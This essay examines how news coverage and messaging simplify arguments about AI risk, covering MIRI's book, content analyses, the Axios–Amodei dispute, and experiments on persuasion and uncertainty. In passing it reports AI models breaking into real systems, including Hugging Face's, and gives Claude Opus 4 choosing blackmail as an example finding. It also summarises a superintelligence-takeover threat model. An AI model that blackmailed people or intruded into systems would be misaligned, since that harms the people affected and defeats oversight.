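MIRI still tried to preserve nuance. It planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complexities the book would have to leave out. It wanted writers who could "restrict themselves to valid arguments", a stricter rule than most campaigns follow. A footnote to the heading "Shut it Down" repeats MIRI's hope that humanity will one day build smarter-than-human systems safely, but readers who see only the heading could think MIRI opposes the technology itself.

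### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book came out in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers don't write a modern AI line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, without understanding what the numbers do.
2. Good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the intended goals. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet people invented contraception.
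3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy and no reason to leave enough for us. It would not need to hate anyone.
4. Humanity would lose a conflict with it.
5. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

They conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Even the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* slightly flattens Yudkowsky and Soares's position. The "If" covers their most important condition, but the title omits another. They make their prediction about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Without that limit, the title implies that superintelligence would be deadly however people built it, which contradicts MIRI's footnote.

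Review headlines changed the claim more. The Guardian's fairly sympathetic review had a headline about "how AI could kill us all". This sounds more reasonable than the title but is less accurate, because the authors say superintelligence *would* kill us all if anyone built it by present methods. Vox's critical review was headlined "'AI will kill everyone' is not an argument. It's a worldview." This keeps the certainty but drops the condition, and puts the result in quotation marks.

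New Scientist's headline was "No, AI isn't going to kill us all, despite what this new book says". The book predicts that AI will kill us all if somebody builds superintelligence, so a reader who expects governments to prevent that could agree with both the headline and the book. All three headlines also refer to "AI", although the prediction does not cover the systems people use today.

A hostile paraphrase can be more careful than these. When MIRI published its strategy in 2024, a LessWrong reader praised its honesty but rejected its argument. The reader estimated that several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% "conditional on no global pause", a condition that both sympathetic and hostile headlines dropped. The reader's own estimate was below 20%. In the same comment, the reader set out MIRI's argument in four steps and warned that MIRI would object to the details.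 It probably would, because in one step the AI improves itself until it is "essentially an immortal god", while the argument in the book requires only an AI capable of defeating humanity.

The underlying disagreement was about evidence. The reader complained that MIRI made no new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check its theory in time. Yudkowsky answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Another reader gave the example of forecasting the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. A third replied that anyone with a climate forecast for 2100 should also have one for 2040. MIRI's bluntness made this argument possible because everyone knew what it was predicting, though being blunt doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true.

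### What each strategy achieved

According to CEA's *Stewardship*, the organisation deliberately gave growth a low priority in 2024, and its strategy for 2025 and 2026 was to resume growth and improve the movement's brand. *Building sustainable momentum*, also from CEA, reports that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024.

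This is good evidence that CEA can attract people when it tries, but it is little evidence about fidelity, because CEA counted participants and didn't measure how well they understood the ideas. The earlier falls followed the FTX scandal, so they don't show that caution failed. A fair test would compare what newcomers believed about effective altruism before and after the 2017 policy, and nobody in the debate over that policy cited such a comparison.

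MIRI's early results mostly concerned its own capacity. Howe reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team grew from two people and hired three in early 2024. It missed its planned launch dates for a new website that year, and some members were disappointed by how little they had published. Staff agreed about AI but disagreed, more than Howe expected, about what would persuade the public. For 2025 the team planned to publish sooner, even when not fully satisfied with the wording, so MIRI too gave up some precision for reach.

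The book became a New York Times bestseller, so the blunt message did reach people. By MIRI's own standard this is only a first step, because its aim was a worldwide halt, which hasn't happened. Sales figures can't show how many readers the book persuaded, or how many politicians would have listened to a gentler version. According to Howe, the team still needed to test some of its ideas about messaging at the end of 2024.

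Effective altruists could test whether talking to journalists makes coverage more accurate. In the discussion of CEA's media policy, a commenter suggested, partly as a joke, that they flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request from a journalist. After enough requests, they could compare the articles written with and without their help, and count how many never appeared. Habryka and Schwiecker could judge the effect only from the interviews they knew about.

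## How news coverage sorts views into camps

Many effective altruists avoided journalists because they expected coverage to distort their views. Several large studies of AI news found that existential risk made up a small share of the coverage and that elite newspapers were often cautious. At least for the years they cover, these studies contradict a common version of the worry, which is that the press mainly sensationalises AI.

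### What the content analyses found

In a content analysis, researchers sort texts into categories by fixed rules and count the results. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) applies this method to 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, such as whether benefits or costs dominated, and their coding agreed closely when the researchers compared it.

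Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles made grandiose promises about AI, and more said it had fallen short of earlier ones. About 90% of the articles dealt mainly with the present. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually because someone was criticising them as hype.

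The tone depended heavily on whom journalists quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The type of story may explain part of this gap, since reporters call developers about product launches and critics about scandals.

The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues think later coverage probably contained more "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with an emphasis on catastrophe.

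João Magalhães and Rik Smit looked for recurring ways of talking about AI in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, rather than simply amplifying hype. The researchers call this "open-ended technological inevitability".

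Magalhães and Smit propose the term "mediated technological drama" for this kind of coverage, in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists become actors in the story as well as its narrators. Existential fears were part of the drama, and all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães still criticises the journalists, because he thinks that treating AI as inevitable served the big technology companies. He would have given more space to people who call for radical resistance, so his complaint is about a missing position rather than exaggeration.

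The largest study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported negative impacts of AI, summarise those impacts and assign each one to a category. Of the 16,312 articles with negative impacts, 50.6% reported societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% reported legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations, and 7.24% reported existential risks.

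That is 7.24% of the articles about harm, or roughly 1,180 articles, and under 3% of the whole sample. The figure is not accurate to two decimal places, because GPT-4o sorted the articles and made errors. When the researchers compared its categories with their own on 1,060 impacts, about 15% were plainly wrong.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), compared the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. It used a different list of seven risk categories, and GPT-4o matched human coders much better (a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, against 0.60 in the 27-country study). Among 12,385 articles reporting harms, the share covering socioeconomic and environmental risks ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa, and the share covering malicious use ranged from 31%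 in the US to 39% in Australia.

None of the seven categories covers extinction alone. The closest, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20% of the American articles, but it also includes chatbots with weak safeguards, so it would be badly wrong to quote that 20% as the share of coverage devoted to AI catastrophe. The two papers also draw on the same news database for the same months, so they do not independently confirm each other.

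### What the counts miss

All these studies measure what articles are about and how they present it. They don't compare an article with what its source said, so they can't detect most flattening. Vicsek and colleagues told their coders to ignore whether an article presented a cost or benefit as possible or certain, unless it called the outcome unlikely. Under that rule, "AI could kill us" and "AI will kill us" count as the same cost.

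A content analysis of risk topics would also put CBS News' accurate report of Hubinger's estimate in the same category as the headline that merged the estimate with Coxon's warning, since both are about existential risk. The 7.24% figure would be the same even if every article about extinction made this kind of error.

A single category can also contain opposite complaints. In the six-country study, malicious use was a prominent subject for both right-wing and left-wing American outlets (43% and 36% of their articles on harms). The right-wing outlets worried that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", and the left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. On AI safety, left-wing outlets wrote about ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-wing outlets were more concerned with AI annihilating humankind.

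The samples also have gaps. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the six-country articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so their results lean towards free news. They also counted articles rather than readers. None of the four studies covers news after October 2024. The press may well have written more about extinction in 2026, when AI companies' own staff were warning about it and models were breaking into real systems.

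So the evidence is against widespread sensationalism up to 2024, but it is little help in judging whether journalists reported individual positions accurately, because a newspaper can be sober in tone and still put people on the wrong side of an argument.

### A conflict needs two sides

Sorting begins with framing, which means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem, cause or remedy stands out. To find the frames people use for AI, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow down or speed up AI development. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to particular frames.

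Framing the AI debate as "slow down or speed up" suits a news story because it gives a reporter two sides to quote. People who want to speed up some uses of AI and stop others don't fit either side. A reporter can leave them out or use only the half of their view that fits, and no organised group will complain. This is how sorting could work, but nobody has measured how often it happens. The debate between Drexler and Smalley is a precedent if Kaplan and Radin are right about how it arose.

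Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named both halves of his view in the title of his essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), he argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity, and that we should admit the danger and then work out how to "tame it and live together". David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, responded, and Axios presented the exchange as part of a "war of words" between the White House and Anthropic over regulation. The disagreement was real, but describing it as a war reduces Clark's position to fear.

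The labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" make the sides easier to name. Semafor wrote of "the accelerationists in the White House" in its account of the same dispute, and judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Some people call themselves accelerationists, but "doomer" more often comes from opponents, as in Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. A reader can't tell from this headline who is wrong or about what. "Doomers" could mean people who think extinction is nearly certain or people who put its probability at 10%, and an argument that refutes the first view may not refute the second. Kaplan also discusses in the interview where he thinks the real risks lie, so his own view is not simply the opposite of doom.

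People who get the label, or would probably get it, describe themselves with more conditions:

- Kokotajlo, whom eWeek called a doomsayer and Prospect counted among the "AI prophets", presented *AI 2027* as only one possible future.
- Hubinger's estimate, as Fortune reported it, leaves room for a nearly 90% chance that AI does not kill everyone within the decade. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).
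- Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in the same week that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The Axios headline kept his "could" but had no room for the alternative in brackets.
- Even MIRI, which the label fits better than most, still hopes for smarter-than-human AI one day.

The title of Astral Codex Ten's 2023 post, "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)", presents being a doomer as a matter of degree. The post lists several people's estimates of the risk from AI. Using one label for all of them would hide a larger disagreement than the one between some "doomers" and their critics.

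Sceptics have the same complaint about how others sort them. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided opinion on AI into two camps, "real and dangerous" and "fake and it sucks", and put himself in the first. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that Newton was wrong about who the sceptics are and what they think.

Newton's camps combine two questions, whether AI works and what is bad about it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because it doesn't work but hospitals and courts will rely on it anyway agrees with half of each camp. With five yes-or-no questions about AI, there are 32 possible combinations of answers, and two camps can represent only two of them exactly. The answers tend to go together, so two camps will describe more people than those numbers suggest, but they will misdescribe anyone whose answers don't fit the usual pattern.

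### "Normal technology" and the missing quadrant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have repeatedly had to explain which camp they do not belong to. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they rejected both utopian and dystopian visions of superintelligence. They wrote in the second sentence that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too.

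Some people nevertheless used the phrase to mean that AI was a disappointment. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, many users were bored or annoyed, and *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)* applied the phrase to their reaction. One Reddit user wrote in a popular post that they were now much less concerned about superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In one heading, they wrote that readers whom disappointment with GPT-5 had nudged towards the thesis possibly didn't understand it. The thesis is about the long chain of causes between more capable AI and its effects on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so people have many opportunities to shape them, even if AI begins to improve itself. Whether a new model is weak or strong is not evidence for or against this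 thesis.

They accepted part of the blame. They wrote that "normal" had probably misled some readers, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world but would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as exceptional. They also thought their claim was so weak that many readers found it almost tautological and looked for a more specific one. Their previous project, a book and newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*, can't have helped, since it gave readers who knew it reason to expect another debunking.

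Some critics of AI also oppose the phrase. In a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), the education writer Audrey Watters quoted the passage about electricity, then discussed the rhetorical effect of calling AI "normal". She read out the framing's main qualification before rejecting it, which is a fairer way to disagree than taking "normal" to mean "dull".

Two weeks earlier, the pair and a colleague had tried a chart instead of a phrase. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and placed it on two axes. They measure how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that delay its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

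Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology's potential and its bottlenecks seriously, and say that too few others do. They think the shortage of such thinking has polarised two communities. One takes only the potential seriously and expects superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. One side predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and the other replies that clinical trials take years no matter who discovers the drug. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but think it should start the discussion, because the next question is whether people can make trials faster.

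The chart puts many AI chief executives in the same quadrant as some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups expect capability to decide everything, though they disagree about whether to welcome it. On the usual line from doomer to accelerationist, the two groups would be at opposite ends, and Kapoor and colleagues would probably be somewhere in the middle. But Kapoor and colleagues don't see their view as a compromise, and their 2025 guide has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between that view and *AI 2027*.

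But the chart also sorts people, and some of them could object to their place on it. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate "technological determinism" with the prediction of a century's progress in a few years, and link to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei may underrate how much slow experiments and human institutions limit what intelligence can achieve, but his essay does discuss those limits.

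*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three claims that many people in AI safety accept: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can agree about where AI is heading and disagree about how fast it will get there without changing sides.

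### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026, Axios published a scoop with a headline saying that AI leaders were clashing "over surrendering human free will". The article, Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, makes claims of varying strength. Its first sentence describes as "a common view" at Anthropic the idea that people should give up "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Further down, the article attributes this view only to "some employees", who expect people to transfer authority to such systems safely and often think it would be right to do so. The mention of free will comes from critics, who say that such a handover would put us on a slippery slope to losing it.

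The headline therefore presents the result critics fear as the subject of the dispute. The title shown when people shared the article goes further in a different way, presenting a view common among staff as an "Anthropic vision".

Mills based the account of internal opinion on unnamed sources, which outsiders can't check, but also collected public remarks by Amodei, which they can.

| Subject | What Amodei had said, according to Mills | Condition or limit |
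|---|---|---|
| Life-critical and safety-critical cases (February 2026) | "we really want to turn it over" to AI | Society will need time to adapt |
| Fully autonomous weapons (February 2026) | They may eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" | If adversaries deploy them first |
| Scientific research (November 2024) | AI systems "will be the leaders" and order humans around | None given |
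| The economy (2024) | AI systems might distribute resources by their own judgment of what to reward | One possible future, and the judgment could derive from human values |
| Decisions in general | People will often "want to stay in charge" | Applies even where AI would decide better |

Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe we should "surrender human free will" and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and described his view on tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software,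 as "mixed".

Axios covered the reply in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), which included the distinction and quoted the CEO as saying that more autonomy for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". The article also reported that he was open to slowing or stopping some uses, to protect jobs or to limit AI's role in building more powerful AI.

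An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting, that the article "speaks for itself" and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The original article gives that response one sentence, in which an Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills did add Amodei's remark about wanting to stay in charge.

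None of the remarks by Amodei that Mills quoted mentions giving up free will. Several do favour letting AI make important decisions, the view that the article's first sentence attributes to people at Anthropic. Amodei's distinction easily accounts for self-driving cars, but it is harder to apply to an AI that distributes an economy's resources, which looks more like governing than completing a task. He had offered that as a possibility, not a plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Castro reports that he did point to earlier essays and interviews arguing for democratic oversight, so the remarks he did not address are presumably those Axios had quoted.

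The report also put predictions of a handover close to wishes for one. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good". Someone who expects humans to lose control and dreads it belongs with the critics, but Mills's wording, that people "will — and in many cases should" give up authority, makes it easy to count that person among the supporters.

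The two sides were closer than the headline implied. Castro reports that earlier in November Sam Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", the same two words Amodei used about governance. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans, so the rival executives were not all on one side.

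Newsweek published Castro's article less than 13 hours after the Axios scoop. The morning's Axios story presented Amodei's company as the home of people who would surrender human agency, while Newsweek's evening article presented him as warning against it. Neither headline included the word "mixed", which he used to describe his own view of automating tasks.

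## What simplified messages do to audiences, and which wordings keep the meaning

The Axios and Newsweek headlines about Amodei would have given readers who saw nothing else opposite ideas of what he wants. Comparing headlines with their sources can't show whether such mistakes do harm, because that depends on the readers. Critics of simplified messages worry that extinction stories distract people from the damage AI is doing now, that caricatures make people resist the real argument, and that people who raise false alarms lose credibility. Researchers have directly tested the claim about distraction, but they don't seem to have directly tested the other two in the case of AI.

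### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

The complaint about distraction was already prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public discusses catastrophic risks, quotes a Nature editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

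Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

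If extinction stories distracted people, those who read them should have given lower ratings to immediate harms than the control group did. Mostly they didn't:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier experiment | Effect of extinction headlines, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
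| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

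The ratings may be unreliable. Participants rated existential and immediate risks about equal in impact, although hardly anything could have a bigger impact than extinction. Perhaps many of them gave a high score to anything that sounded serious. The rewriting may also be a weakness, since Belem and colleagues found that language models often change a sentence's certainty when they put it into news style.

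A short survey experiment also can't test the kind of distraction that Nature's editors had in mind. A respondent can raise every rating at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a government has a limited number of officials who understand AI. If ministers held a summit on extinction and postponed a law on biased hiring software, that would be distraction even if the public stayed as worried about bias as before. To detect it, researchers would need to track what newspapers printed and what legislatures debated over several years. The content analyses of AI news suggest that large-scale distraction in the press was unlikely up to 2024, because extinction took up so little of the coverage, but they don't measure what governments did.

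Studies that follow people over time come closer to ordinary life and can pick up slow changes that an experiment with five headlines would miss. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, linked Dutch news coverage of ChatGPT to changes in survey panel members' views of it. But people choose their own news, hear about ChatGPT from colleagues and try it themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of any change is due to the coverage.

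### How the no-distraction result was itself retold

Hoes and Gilardi concluded in their results section that they did not find "consistent evidence" of distraction in three short experiments. Their title makes the firmer claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract". On LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the result as a refutation, stating that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and "the claim simply is not true".

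People who dislike talk of extinction could use the same study. The headline of the university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, compares the two kinds of risk but leaves out distraction, which was the reason for the study. Hoes's own post announcing the paper reported the main result correctly but called the existential risks "sci-fi doom". None of these versions misstates what people said in the survey. But readers could easily take the headline to mean that present risks *are* worse, when the experiments measured only what people think.

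### Resistance and false alarms

A caricature of an argument could do lasting damage. According to the psychological theory of inoculation, people who hear a weak version of an argument together with its refutation become harder to persuade with the strong version. Someone who has laughed at the claim that AI will kill us all because it loves paperclips might stop listening when a researcher starts to explain how training can produce unintended goals.

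It is plausible that a simple version of the argument about AI risk gets in the way of the real one, but no experiment seems to have compared people who saw a caricature and then the real argument with people who saw only the real argument. Drexler, Narayanan and Kapoor, and 80,000 Hours have complained of this problem, which is some evidence, but they have an interest in the matter and had no comparison group.

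In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that people also resist a blunt message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it reminds them of their own death, and they protect themselves by dismissing it. If so, an accurate summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's view would meet as much resistance as a caricature. But the theory comes from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

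One small study points the other way. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so they had not simply dismissed what they read. However, the result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to alignment.

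False alarms are harder to study because a warning must first prove wrong. The nearest evidence comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on focus groups that recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and people stopped treating talk of future catastrophes as fearmongering.

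This shows that some people doubted the warnings, but not that earlier false alarms were the reason. They may have distrusted the three men, or wondered why anyone would build something they considered so dangerous. A better test would measure the same people's trust in AI forecasters before and after a well-publicised date passes without the predicted event. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, somebody could run that test on readers of *AI 2027*. Half of them should first read that 2027 was the mode, to see whether knowing this protects the forecasters' credibility.

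### Which messages about AI risk move people

Campaigners are less interested in lasting harm than in which message works, and several groups have tested messages since late 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. The table compares this survey with the other tests.

| Test | Sample | Message | Result | Who was behind it |
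|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people in the US, October 2025 | 18 short messages on six themes | Jobs came first and existential risk last; the scores are relative | The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 of about 180 people at the event, March 2026 | A 13-minute talk, then a moderated conversation and questions | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | The moderator and the speaker |
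| Hou and colleagues, articles on danger | 97 people in the US, January to May 2026 | Excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks | Very strong evidence of a less positive view of AI's effect on society | University researchers with US and South Korean public funding |
| Engagious | Focus groups of conservatives and liberals, July and August 2026; numbers not given | Executives' warnings, later replaced by the Hugging Face incident | A "sizable persuasive effect", with no figure | Engagious; no sponsor named |

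Trippenbach and colleagues showed people four messages at a time and asked which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Each person answered 15 of these questions and so saw each of the 18 messages about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18 = 3.3). The method is good at ranking messages because people can't rate every message highly, but the message in last place may still work. The results therefore don't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines changed what people thought AI could do.

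Each theme's rank also depends on only three messages. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so low that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The body of the paper reports that it came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the test, repeats the abstract's stronger wording on its web page *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. That wording could mislead a campaigner planning to speak at universities.

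Kestin and Soares' survey would be just as easy to flatten. They report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from bands, and these figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% bands. The average rose by only six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded". A headline saying that a Harvard audience put the chance of extinction at 70% would omit all of this, and also that the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

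Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to support any conclusion about experts. The survey also had no control group, and some people may have felt they should give a higher answer after listening to Soares for an hour.

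### A persuasive message can still be misunderstood

All four tests measured whether people changed their minds or found a message compelling, but none checked whether people could say afterwards what the speaker had claimed. After Engagious added the Hugging Face incident to its script, participants started mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, perhaps partly because the new script itself brought up science fiction. The message was clearly persuasive, but someone who now expects the plot of *The Terminator* has not understood the incident.

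People may also reject a message they have misread. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined reactions to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of people had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, often climate change. But the statement calls for making extinction risk a priority "alongside" other risks, not above them. Someone who ranks climate change first could consistently agree with it, so some of these people may have objected to a claim the statement doesn't make.

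Some researchers measure more than persuasion. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on explaining the risks of asking chatbots about health, separately measured how far people trusted language models, whether they preferred them to an existing alternative for particular tasks, and how confident they were in judging when to rely on them. These measures come closer to testing understanding, because a good warning should help people tell safe uses from unsafe ones, not just scare them off. But people can be confident in their judgement and still judge badly, so only questions with right and wrong answers would measure how well they judge.

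### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers sometimes drop hedges because they think readers will trust them less if they admit to doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website that tested this. The researchers added uncertainty to news-like texts, either in words or as a numerical range. Some texts covered contested subjects such as climate change and immigration.

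People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A numerical range barely affected trust. People's existing beliefs affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. That is encouraging for people writing about AI, whose readers often have strong opinions.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

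Readers differ in ways these averages don't show. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several studies of environmental health risks found that ranges made an official source seem honest and competent for 25% to 49% of participants, and dishonest or incompetent for 8% to 20%. In another study, women with less education found a confidence interval for the benefits of breast screening confusing and trusted the information less. A range may therefore need a few words of explanation.

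The results may not fully apply to AI forecasts. A range around a count of COVID-19 cases reflects the limits of the data, but Hinton calls his 10–20% a wild guess, and readers might take the range as a sign that somebody calculated it.

A small loss of trust when a writer hedges isn't always bad, because readers should believe an uncertain claim less firmly than a well-established one. Hedging would fail if readers trusted the honest writer less than the overconfident one, but there is little sign that numerical ranges have this effect.

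### "AI models blackmail people"

A sentence can mislead even if it contains no wrong number and omits no "may". Linguists use the term "generics" for unquantified statements about a whole category, such as "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" and "AI models blackmail people". Readers can't tell from either sentence how many statins or models it covers.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. They also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

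| Compared with the generic version, on five-point scales | Past tense | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| How widely the finding applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of reading more, sharing or using it | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The past tense made a finding sound narrower but no less believable, and if anything people found it slightly more credible. "Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail" should have the same advantage over "Claude Opus 4 chooses blackmail" without adding any words, though the experiment did not include any findings about AI.

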